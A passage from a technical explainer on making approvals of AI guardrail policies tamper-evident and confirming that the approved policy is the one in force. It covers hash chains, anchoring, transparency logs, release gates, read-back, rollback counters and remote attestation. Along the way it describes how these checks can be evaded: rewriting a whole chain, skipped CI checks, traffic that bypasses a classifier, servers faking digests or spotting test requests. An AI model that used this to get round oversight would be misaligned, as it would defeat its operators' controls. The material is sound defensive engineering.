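| Results | Counts for the candidate and the active policy in each pool, and any earlier failed attempts |
| People | Who drafted the change and who approved it |
| Times | When the tests ran, when the approver signed, and when the result expires |

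Counts are more useful than percentages. "60 of 5,000" lets a reader work out a confidence bound, while "1.2%" doesn't.

An operator that rents a model from a supplier can't hash the model's weights, so it has to rely on the supplier's version name, which may be too general. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a format for signed records of the work of AI coding agents, with separate fields for the model requested and the model actually used. In the paper's example, the first field contains Claude Opus 4.8 and the second contains a dated version of it. A record with only the first name couldn't show whether the supplier had changed the model since the test.

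### Hash functions and canonical form

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short digest of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. Its digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and its digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same digest, but even a tiny change to the input gives a digest that looks unrelated.

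There are more possible files than digests, so some files must share a digest. The method depends on collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find two such files. For SHA-256, finding a pair by trial and error would take roughly 2<sup>128</sup> attempts (about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>).

A hash function works on bytes and takes no account of what they mean. Many systems store settings as JSON, a text format of named values, and two programs can write the same settings differently:

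```
{"policy": "v16", "limit": 1.50}
{"limit":1.5,"policy":"v16"}
```

These two lines have different digests, so a program that only opened and saved the file could seem to have tampered with it. Converting the data to a single canonical form before hashing prevents this. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman define such a form in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785. The scheme removes spaces between elements, sorts the names at every level, writes each number in one fixed way (4.50 becomes 4.5, and 2e-3 becomes 0.002) and encodes the result in UTF-8, a standard way of storing text as bytes. Both lines above then become the second one.

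The scheme preserves the order of lists and the exact contents of text, including spaces. This suits guardrail policies, since a classifier that reads a policy in plain language may give different results if a comma moves or a list of intents is reordered. It also means that an "é" stored as one character gets a different digest from an "é" stored as an "e" plus an accent, although they look identical on screen.

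Large numbers can cause the opposite problem, where a changed record keeps the same digest. The scheme treats numbers as double-precision values, which can't represent every integer above 9,007,199,254,740,991, so two neighbouring 17-digit request numbers could round to the same value. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing such numbers as text.

An operator can avoid canonicalization by keeping the exact bytes it hashed and never rewriting them. It still needs a canonical form if two systems store the policy differently and someone has to compare the two copies.

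### A chain of three records

In a hash chain, each record contains the digest of the previous record. Suppose the travel company limits false blocks to 1.5% but approved version 18 at 1.8% as an exception, then approved two more versions in the usual way. The digests here are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Record | Contents | Digest of the previous record | Digest of this record |
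| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Version 18, false-block rate 1.8%, approved | none | a41c |
| 2 | Version 19, false-block rate 1.1%, approved | a41c | 5d02 |
| 3 | Version 20, false-block rate 1.2%, approved | 5d02 | c7e9 |

The last column isn't stored in the record it describes, because anyone can compute it.

If someone changes 1.8% to 0.8% in the first record to hide the exception, that record's digest becomes 90bf, but record 2 still contains the original digest, a41c. A checker who recomputes the first record's digest and compares it with the value in record 2 finds the mismatch.

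The forger can replace a41c with 90bf in record 2. This changes record 2's digest to e316, so the check between records 2 and 3 fails. If the forger then updates record 3, every check within the log passes. The final digest has changed from c7e9 to 2a78, but no later record contains the old value. A laptop could repair a chain of a million records this way within seconds.

A hash chain on its own therefore reveals a changed record only if the editor can't also rewrite all the later ones. The operator usually controls the whole log, and so can change records without the chain revealing it.

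Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, state this limit for a system that authorizes the actions of robots controlled by language models. Their chain computes

*L*<sub>i</sub> = H(*L*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ mid ‖ *i* ‖ *a*<sub>i</sub> ‖ *s*<sub>i</sub> ‖ *t*<sub>i</sub> ‖ *d*<sub>i</sub> ‖ *e*<sub>i</sub>)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The inputs are the previous digest, the identifier of the robot's mission, the record's position in the log, the proposed action, the state of the robot and its surroundings, the time, the decision, and a digest of the supporting evidence. For a guardrail policy, the approval record would take the place of the mission, action and state.

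Joining a record's fields without separators before hashing can give different records the same digest. For example, if a version number is followed by a count of misses, "version 1, 23 misses" and "version 12, 3 misses" both become 123. The proof in *AuthGuard-R* therefore assumes an encoding in which two different records never produce the same bytes. A canonical JSON record meets this condition because every value has a name and clear boundaries.

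### Signatures and anchoring

The log's keeper can use a secret key to add a digital signature to a digest. Others can verify the signature with the matching public key, but they can't forge one without the secret key. Because each digest in a chain depends on all the earlier records, a signature on the latest digest covers the whole log.

If the travel company signs c7e9, an analyst who can edit the log but doesn't have the key can't produce a valid signature for 2a78. The company can, and so can anyone who steals the key. Signatures also don't prevent deletion. If the company had signed 5d02 when record 2 was the latest, it could delete record 3 and present that older signature, which is still valid.

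Anchoring deals with both problems. The log's keeper gives the latest digest to a party it doesn't control, such as an auditor, a major customer or a public log. Anyone who later receives the log can recompute its digests and compare them with the anchored one. Chepuri and Srivastava prove that, once a digest is anchored, nobody can change, insert, delete or reorder the records it covers without detection, unless they can break the hash function. A changed record gives the hash function a different input, so the altered chain can end in the same digest only if two different inputs produced the same output somewhere along it, which is called a collision. The proof assumes that the system wrote the records correctly to begin with.

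Records added since the last anchor have no such protection. If the company anchors its log every Friday, it can rewrite Monday's approval until Friday. *AuthGuard-R* recommends anchoring after every privileged action in high-risk uses and perhaps only once per mission in a low-risk simulator. There is little reason to delay anchoring policy approvals, since even a company that changes its rules as often as Cloudflare did would lodge only about eight digests a day.

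An anchor also shows that a record existed by a certain date, so the operator can't backdate an approval to before an incident. But the anchored digest is useful only if someone, such as an auditor, requests the records and compares them with it.

### Merkle trees and transparency logs

A hash chain is awkward when an outsider wants to check one record. To show that the first of a million records leads to the latest digest, the operator has to hand over every later record, and these may contain confidential details. A Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs, allows a much shorter proof.

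Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), use such a tree for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. They note that the mechanism could log any kind of data. In the version of their seven-entry example below, the letters on the bottom row are the digests of records 1 to 7, and every other digest is the hash of the two below it.

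```
               root
            /        \
          k            l
        /   \        /   \
       g     h      i     j
      / \   / \    / \    |
     a   b c   d  e   f   j
     1   2 3   4  5   6   7
```

To prove that record 4 is in the log, the operator supplies the record and three digests: *c*, *g* and *l*. The checker hashes the record to get *d*, combines *c* and *d* to get *h*, combines *g* and *h* to get *k*, and combines *k* and *l* to get the root. If the result equals the anchored root, record 4 is in the log. This is an inclusion proof, and it doesn't reveal the other six records.

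Each extra digest doubles the number of records that a proof can cover. Twenty digests are enough for 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) records and take up 640 bytes with SHA-256.

A consistency proof shows that the log has grown and its old records are unchanged. Suppose a customer saved the root when the log had three records. That root was the hash of *g* and *c*. The operator now supplies *c*, *d*, *g* and *l*. The customer first combines *g* and *c* to confirm the old root, then combines *c* and *d* to get *h* and continues up to the new root as before. If both roots match, the first three records are the same in both trees. For a log of about a million records, a consistency proof needs at most 21 digests.

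Records and pairs of digests get different prefixes before hashing, so nobody can pass off a pair of digests from inside the tree as a record.

A transparency log also issues a signed receipt, which is in effect the log operator's promise to include the entry. If the log later can't produce an inclusion proof for that entry, the holder can use the receipt to show that the operator broke the promise. Certificate Transparency is meant to get browsers to refuse unlogged certificates. A guardrail operator could similarly configure its software to refuse any policy that lacks proof that its approval record is in the log.

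A dishonest log operator can still show different trees to different people, each with valid proofs. The specification leaves this problem to other mechanisms, so users have to trust the operator to some extent. Customers can catch the deception by comparing the roots they have received.

For a company with a few hundred approval records and one auditor who may read them all, a hash chain with regular anchoring is probably enough. A hash tree is worth the extra work when many outsiders need to check individual records and shouldn't see the rest.

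### Signed evidence and the gate that reads it

A release gate can require signed evidence in a standard format. One such format is the in-toto Statement, from an open framework for recording how people and programs produce software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines its main parts, which could hold the following for the travel company:

| Part | Contents for version 16 |
| --- | --- |
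| Subject | The policy's name and digest |
| Predicate type | An identifier for this kind of evidence, such as "guardrail release test" |
| Predicate | The test sets, limits, results, approver and times |

The statement goes inside a signed wrapper called a DSSE envelope, which holds the encoded statement, a label for its type, and one or more signatures, each with an identifier for the signer's key. Anyone who controls the storage can still delete the whole file, as Kainan and Hershman of JFrog point out, so "tamper-evident" is a more accurate description than "tamper-proof", the term used in *Evidence Envelope*, JFrog's manual for a product that stores such files.

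Their design has a gate that checks the evidence before a change moves forward:

1. An authorized signer must have signed the statement.
2. The predicate type must be the one that the gate expects.
3. The subject must match a digest that the gate obtained independently.
4. Each log that the statement cites must still have the digest given for it.
5. The contents must meet the operator's rules, for example by naming a human reviewer.

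The third check stops someone from attaching version 16's genuine evidence to version 17. The gate must compute the digest of the policy awaiting release itself, because a digest copied from the statement would always match. If any evidence is missing, the gate blocks the release. Kainan and Hershman report no results from using this design, so nobody yet knows how often it would stop a bad release or delay a good one.

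They also warn about a setting on GitHub, where many teams store policies written as code. A team can require a check to succeed before GitHub merges a change, but GitHub also accepts a check that reports "skipped" or "neutral". Suppose the travel company runs its evidence check only on changes labeled "policy". If an analyst forgets the label, GitHub skips the check and allows the merge. The company can avoid this by running the check on every change and having it fail unless it finds valid evidence.

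### Tying a verdict to one run

A signed result could still be the best of several attempts, or come from an old test. Fabric's *Gates and evidence*, the documentation for a commercial release system, describes rules against both. When someone requests an evaluation, the system stores an identifier for that run. It later accepts only a verdict that has the same identifier and comes from a system account. The log keeps results that people enter by hand, but those results can't unlock a production release.

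Storing each request before its result is known also helps expose repeated attempts. If an analyst requests ten runs and reports one pass, the log should contain nine other requests that somebody has to explain. This works only if the analyst can't run the same test privately first, so access to the held-out cases has to go through the system that issues the identifiers.

Fabric also gives each result an expiry time, after which the operator must rerun the test. If the operator already retests whenever the classifier, the main model or a shared list changes, the expiry time mainly covers changes that no version number records, such as new kinds of attack or new customer habits. An expiry time of a few days might be long enough to get from test to release, and a longer one would leave more time for such changes.

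The person who requests a release can't approve it, and nobody can approve the same release twice. Customers choose how many approvals they need, how many must come from people, and whether AI agents may supply the others. The record therefore has to show which approvers were human. The first approval locks these settings until the decision is complete, so a manager can't lower the required number partway through. Changing the settings after that requires reopening the decision, which cancels the approvals already given.

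Fabric claims that its design makes it impossible for anyone to forget the tests or approve their own change. The vendor's claim can be true only if nobody can bypass the software or use two accounts.

### Which safeguard detects which threat

| Threat | Does a hash chain alone detect it? | What else detects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone edits an old entry and leaves the later ones alone | Yes | An anchored digest |
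| Someone removes the latest entries | No | A digest anchored after those entries, or a receipt for one of them |
| Someone replaces the whole log | No | Any digest anchored before the replacement |
| A thief uses the signing key | No | Anchored digests for changes to old entries, and an approver who spots an approval that he or she never gave |
| The operator shows different logs to different people | No | Readers who compare their latest digests |
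| Someone enters a false result | No | An independent rerun of the test |

A stolen key is most dangerous when it is used to forge new entries, because these don't conflict with the anchored history. One defence is to require several signatures. In *AuthGuard-R*, a high-risk action needs approval from a set number of key holders, and a thief with fewer keys can't forge that approval. Approvers can also monitor the log for entries in their names, as website owners can watch certificate logs for certificates they never requested.

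The last threat is a record that is already false when it enters the log. Hashing can't detect this because a digest only shows that the record hasn't changed since then. If the travel company's test found 90 false blocks in 5,000 cases and an analyst entered 40, hashing, signing and anchoring would all preserve the false figure. Kainan and Hershman likewise note that a signature doesn't show that a statement is true or that it includes every relevant fact.

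The digests make a false result easier to expose. An auditor can ask for the policy, classifier, test set and scoring code, confirm that each matches the record, and run the test again. The new result may differ slightly because some classifiers change a few answers between runs. If the rerun found 87 false blocks, an original count of 90 would be plausible, but 40 would need an explanation. An operator that has thrown away the test set or can no longer run the old classifier can't offer this check, even if it has kept the digests.

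### Committing to test prompts without publishing them

Operators have good reason to keep test prompts secret, because published attacks would help attackers and a published held-out set would soon stop being held out. An operator can instead use what cryptographers call a commitment, publishing a digest of the test set before running the test and showing the prompts to an auditor later. If the auditor computes the same digest from those prompts, they can be confident that the operator didn't swap in easier ones after seeing the results.

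A Merkle tree of the prompts lets the auditor check them without seeing them all. The operator commits to the root, and the auditor then picks 60 of the 5,000 benign cases at random. The operator supplies each one with an inclusion proof of at most 13 digests. If one case in 20 has the wrong label, the sample has about a 95% chance of containing at least one mislabeled case.

A plain digest doesn't hide a value that outsiders can guess. A false-block rate given to one decimal place has only 1,001 possible values, from 0.0% to 100.0%, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly to find the match. Many attack prompts come from public benchmarks, so an attacker could hash those prompts to learn which ones the operator tests and, more usefully, which ones it doesn't.

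The remedy is a salt, a long random value that the operator hashes together with the secret:

commitment = H(salt ‖ value)

With a random 128-bit salt, a guesser would have to try about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> salts for every possible value. The salt stays secret until the operator reveals the value. Each prompt needs its own salt, because otherwise revealing one prompt to an auditor would also reveal the salt that hides the rest. An operator that loses a salt can no longer prove what the commitment contained.

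Salts also help with personal data. If a customer asks the company to erase a request that it used as a test case, the company can delete both the request and its salt. The commitment stays in the log, so the chain still verifies, but nobody can use the commitment to confirm a guess about what the customer wrote. However, nobody can rerun that test case after the deletion.

An operator can commit to its limits in the same way before the tests start. However, it could secretly commit to three sets of limits and later reveal only the one its candidate met. To prevent this, the operator has to tie each commitment to a test run in the same log, where an auditor can ask about any commitment whose limits it never revealed.

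### Who checks the records, and whether the law requires it

Most approval records will only have internal readers, such as a reviewer deciding on the next version or an engineer investigating an incident. Large customers may ask for them, and some AI developers will also face outside auditors under SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies. The audit covers compliance with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risks, such as expert-level help with biological weapons. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor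 also assesses the developer's internal controls. A guardrail like Anthropic's biology classifier would probably fall within such an audit if the developer relies on it to reduce one of those risks, but the travel company's e-mail rules would not.

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the lead auditor signs the report. The developer must publish a redacted copy and keep an unredacted one for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. According to DLA Piper (2026), this is the only AI law in the United States that requires a third-party audit, and it gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

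The audit rules in the European Union's AI Act don't require tamper-evident records. The Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and companies to keep those logs for at least six months, starting in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Kainan and Hershman reviewed these duties and found no prescribed format for a record like theirs, and the provisions they quote don't mention hashing or signatures. They also found that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't specify a signed record of this kind.

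Tamper evidence could still be useful to an Illinois auditor. The Act lets a developer forbid the auditor to copy or remove materials, restrict note-taking, and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. An auditor could ask to take away only the log's latest digest, which is 32 bytes long and reveals no trade secrets. A year later, the same auditor or a successor could use it to check whether anyone had altered the old records.

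## How does read-back show that the approved policy is the one in force?

An approval record can be accurate while the servers enforce a different policy. Someone may have edited the text after the tests, or a server may still have an earlier version in memory. Read-back means reading a policy again after storing or loading it, and comparing its digest with that of the approved policy.

Nobody seems to have described read-back for AI guardrails under that name, but other fields already use its parts. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) covers rules for admitting devices to a network. One rule compares the policy file's hash with a known-good baseline and raises an alert if they differ. This guards against an insider who changes the policy to give an attacker more access.

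### The procedure

1. Freeze the candidate policy as a snapshot and compute its digest.
2. Test that snapshot. The test program hashes the exact bytes it loads and stores the digest with the results.
3. Approve that digest, and not just a version name.
4. Write the policy to the production store.
5. Read it back by a separate path, such as another program with read-only access.
6. Recompute the digest and compare it with the one in the approval record.
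7. Ask every server that enforces the policy for the digest of the rules it has loaded.
8. Record the digests, the time, and any servers that didn't answer.

The separate path matters because the program that wrote the policy may still have its own copy. If the store cuts off any text after 4,000 characters, that program could still return the full policy from memory, with the right digest. A second program reading from the store would get the shortened policy and a different digest.

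The servers need their own check because they may not have loaded the stored policy. Uber sends approved snapshots to its servers as configuration rather than new code, according to Pal and colleagues, so the software version alone doesn't identify the policy. Each server has to compute the digest from the rules in its memory, because a digest copied from a label on the file would match the approved one even if the rules had failed to load.

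If the stored copy doesn't match, the operator leaves the active policy in force, saves the faulty copy for investigation, and writes the approved one again. If a server reports the digest of the previous active policy, it is probably slow to update, so the operator can give it a few minutes before taking it out of service. If a server reports a digest that appears in no approval record, it is enforcing rules that nobody approved and should stop handling requests at once.

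The operator needs to read back the active policy from every guardrail server, because each server usually judges requests on its own. If 11 of 20 servers had the new policy, the other nine would still apply the old one to about 45% of requests. Some other systems need only a majority of servers to load a new policy. *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (Nazir, Rehmani and colleagues, 2026) describes one that controls access to data such as patient records. Several nodes vote on each request, and only nodes with the active policy may take part, so one outdated node can't grant access alone.

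A match also shows only that the approved policy was in force at the moment of the check. With hourly checks, an unapproved policy could be in force for almost an hour before anyone noticed, and it would go undetected if someone restored the approved one before the next check.

### An edit between testing and approval

Suppose the travel company tests an editable draft of version 21. The draft lets the assistant send an itinerary to an address "that the account holder types in the chat". It has the digest 3f7a and passes its tests on Monday. On Tuesday an analyst tidying the wording changes "the account holder" to "the user", which changes the digest to b810. Someone posing as the traveller's secretary could now have the itinerary sent anywhere. On Wednesday a manager reads Monday's results and approves "version 21", although those results came from the earlier wording.

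Read-back won't catch this if the release program computes the approved digest from the draft on Wednesday. The program would record b810 as approved, and the company would get b810 again when it stored the policy and read it back. The approved digest therefore has to come from the test results. The program would then find that 3f7a and b810 differ, and the company would have to restore Monday's text or test the new one.

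Amazon Bedrock has a check of this kind for its Automated Reasoning policies, the logical rules a guardrail uses to check a model's answers. AWS's *Deploy your Automated Reasoning policy in your application* explains that people edit a draft and save it as a numbered version that nobody can change. A program that creates a version must supply the hash of the policy definition, so that the saved version is the one the operator tested.

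The protection depends on when the operator obtains that hash. The manual's example fetches the current hash immediately before creating the version, so in the travel company's case it would fetch the hash of Tuesday's text and save that text. To catch the edit, the company would have to store the hash when it ran the test and supply that hash on Wednesday. The request should then fail, though the manual doesn't describe the error. The manual's instructions for the web console don't mention a hash, so people who save versions there need to compare the definitions themselves.

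The hash check also covers only one route into production. An operator can instead export a saved version as a file and let a deployment tool create a policy from it. The tool uses whatever definition the file contains, so someone could change a rule in the file after the tests. Reading the policy back after deployment would reveal the change.

### Saved and enforced revisions

PayPal's gateway for AI traffic, which handles millions of requests a day, shows administrators both the policy revision they have saved and the one the gateway is enforcing (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026, *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*). Its policies mainly control who may use which model and how much they may spend, but some block prompts that contain sensitive data.

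The saved revision can differ from the one in force for ordinary reasons. Administrators save a change in a database, a separate program builds a bundle of policies from it, and the gateway's servers check for new bundles and load them. If a server can't load a new bundle, it keeps the last good one. This avoids an outage, but an administrator who saw only the saved revision would assume that the new rules were in force.

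A digest computed from the loaded rules would be stronger evidence than a revision number, because it would also reveal a damaged copy.

PayPal writes each policy change and its audit entry in the same database transaction, a group of writes that either all succeed or all fail. If the two were written separately, a crash between them could leave a change with no record of who made it, or an entry for a change that was never saved. The servers load the saved policy later, outside the transaction, so an operator with the same design would need to add a second entry once read-back had confirmed which servers were enforcing the change.

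The gateway also guards against edits during review. PayPal can tie an approval to the exact differences the reviewer saw, so that the system detects later edits. A program that changes the model catalogue must specify which revision it started from, and the gateway rejects the change if someone else has updated the entry since. This prevents one person from unknowingly overwriting another's work.

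### Old policies with valid signatures

A signature doesn't show that a policy is current. If the travel company signed version 19 last month and later closed a gap with version 20, the signature on version 19 is still valid. An attacker who controls the storage or the network could send version 19 to the servers again, which is called a replay attack. Read-back would find the wrong digest after the servers had loaded version 19, but refusing to load it is better.

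*PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) uses a counter to reject out-of-date policies. Its system runs on confidential virtual machines, which are rented computers whose hardware protects their memory from the cloud provider, and its policies determine which programs may run. Each signed policy package contains a number called an epoch. If the epoch is out of date, the system rejects the package and leaves the policy in force unchanged. The epoch has to be inside the signed package, because otherwise an attacker could put a new number on an old policy.

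A simple rule that the version number must always rise would also stop the company from returning to version 19 after finding a fault in version 20. The servers can't distinguish the two situations using only the policies. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) describes the same difficulty for the memory of a language model. If the model reads value A, then B, then A again, the fact may have changed back, or the model may have reread an old document. The sequence is identical in both cases, so only a separate, trusted signal can show which one occurred.

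For software releases, Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, make a rollback a new step forward. The operator issues the old contents again under a higher number, and a log records the decision. Applied to the travel company, with 41 as the highest number its servers have accepted, the rule works like this:

| Package | Counter | Digest of the rules | Result |
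| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker resends version 19 | 40 | 8e15 | Refused |
| Company signs version 19 again as a rollback | 42 | 8e15 | Accepted |

The digest covers only the rules and not the counter, which is stored beside it in the signed package. Version 19 therefore keeps its old digest, and its approval record still applies.

The system can also mark a version as withdrawn, which prevents anyone from restoring it. This would suit a guardrail policy with a serious known gap. The mark stays in the log, so an auditor can distinguish a deliberate withdrawal from a missing record. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account can still order a rollback to any eligible version, but can't hide the rollback. In tests on a software release pipeline, the safeguards added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to the build time of complex ones.

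The counter needs protection because an attacker who can reset a server's record of the highest number it has accepted can make old packages work again. Burke and colleagues use a hardware counter that nobody can turn back. A newly installed guardrail server has no earlier number to compare against, so it would need to get the current one from a trusted source before loading its first policy.

### What happens when software acts on an old policy

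In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of handling a change to the policy that determines which actions are allowed in a system of cooperating AI agents. They ran each method on 240 cases, and in 120 of them the current policy authorized an action that the task required.

| Method | Wrong actions carried out | Authorized actions completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
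| Use a saved copy of the old policy | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Read the current policy again | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Read it again, then check the version | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

Rereading the policy prevented all but one of the wrong actions. The version check then blocked that one, but it also blocked 37 authorized actions. A proposed action could pass only if it was correctly tied to the current policy version and to its source records, and only 170 of the 240 proposals were.

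In a separate set of cases, the researchers ran the version check on proposals that agents had made under the old policy. The check stopped every wrong action, but the agents completed none of the 120 authorized ones. Telling an agent what was wrong and letting it retry once didn't help. When agents read the current policy before making a proposal, they completed all 120. So a guardrail server that finds its policy out of date needs to load the current one, because refusing requests doesn't get legitimate work done.

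The percentages probably don't carry over to guardrails. The old policy gave the wrong result in every case, which suggests that the researchers had reversed every permission, while a normal update changes only a few rules. Also, language models wrote the proposals that failed the version check, whereas a guardrail server's version number comes from ordinary software, which should make far fewer mistakes. An operator that blocks requests whenever it can't confirm the version still has to count any legitimate requests it blocks as false blocks.

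### What a matching digest can't show

A compromised server can report the approved digest while enforcing other rules, because the digest isn't secret. The operator can make this harder by sending a fresh random number and asking for a hash of that number together with the policy. The server then needs the policy's text to answer, but it could keep a copy just for this purpose.

Mao and Chang move the measurements out of the operating system and into a more privileged part of the machine, so that a compromised operating system can't falsify them. But their design relies on the operating system to pass on each request to run a program, and a sufficiently compromised one might not pass them on.

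The right policy can also be loaded but not applied to any traffic. In Bedrock, a saved version does nothing until someone adds it to a guardrail and the application calls that guardrail. Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for 133 million contractor exchanges, and a correct digest for their rules would not have revealed this. An operator can look for such gaps by comparing independent request counts from the main model and the input guardrail. If the model answered 1,000,000 requests in a day and the guardrail recorded decisions on only 940,000, at least 60,000 requests bypassed the guardrail.

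The model that applies the rules may also change while the rules and their digest stay the same. An operator can hash the model's files during read-back if it runs the model itself, but not if it rents access to the model.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a verifier check which program a distant computer is running without trusting the computer's operator. The program runs in an isolated area that the hardware protects. When the program loads, the hardware or its firmware computes a hash of it, called a measurement, and later signs a statement containing that measurement. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with one computed from a trusted copy of the program.

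Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, apply this to guardrails. They put an open-source guardrail and its configuration in the protected area and run the developer's private agent behind it. For each answer, the signed statement also contains

*d* = H(*x*, *r*)

where H is a hash function, *x* is the user's request and *r* is the response. This ties the statement to one exchange, so a developer can't attach it to an answer that never went through the guardrail.

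The researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, and the check detected it every time. It also detected all 100 altered responses and all 100 altered statements. The protected area made the guardrails and the agent's answers 25% to 38% slower, and the computer they rented for it cost about 18 times as much per hour as one that could run the agent alone. Producing a statement took another 98 milliseconds, nearly all of the 100 milliseconds that Uber allows for a guardrail call, so a busy service might produce statements only occasionally or on request.

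Attestation doesn't fully solve the problem of a changing model. Jin and colleagues called their safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, through an outside service, so the signed statement covered the code that made the call but not the model that answered. *AI Identity* (2026) draws the same distinction and mentions SVIP, a separate method for showing that a particular model produced a particular output.

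Even a perfect proof that the guardrail ran is little evidence of how well it works. In the same experiments, Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe examples and flagged 11% of the safe ones. The public also needs the guardrail's code to compute the expected measurement, and a malicious developer can use that code to practise getting around the guardrail. A company with a private policy could give the code to an auditor instead, but its customers would then have to trust the auditor.

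### Replaying test cases on the live system

An operator can also send requests with known right answers through the live service and check the responses. This tests the policy, the classifier and the connections between them together, along the same route customers use.

The most useful test cases are those that the old and new policies treat differently. When the travel company moves from version 14 to version 16, it can test a request to send an itinerary to a spouse. Version 14 blocks the request and version 16 allows it, so a block suggests that the old policy is still running. The company should also test secretary attacks that version 15 let through, in case it deployed that version by mistake. Classifiers sometimes change their answers between runs, so the company needs several cases of each kind before it draws a conclusion.

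A few requests can easily miss one faulty server. If the service spreads requests evenly at random over 20 servers, 20 requests have a 36% chance of all missing the faulty one. It takes 59 requests to have a 95% chance of reaching it.

Replay can also reveal a large change in a model. After an update like the worst one in Shire and Kim's tests, the expected number of blocks on 200 benign cases would rise from about 2 to 30, which the operator would easily notice. A rise in the block rate from 1% to 1.5% would add only one block on average, which the operator couldn't distinguish from chance.

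The requests have to come from test accounts whose output goes somewhere harmless, or the travel assistant might e-mail a real customer's itinerary. The operator should use old regression cases and save the held-out ones for the gate. Someone who controls a server could learn to recognize the test requests and answer only those correctly. Changing the accounts, timing and wording makes that harder, but each reworded request needs a check that the expected answer is still right.
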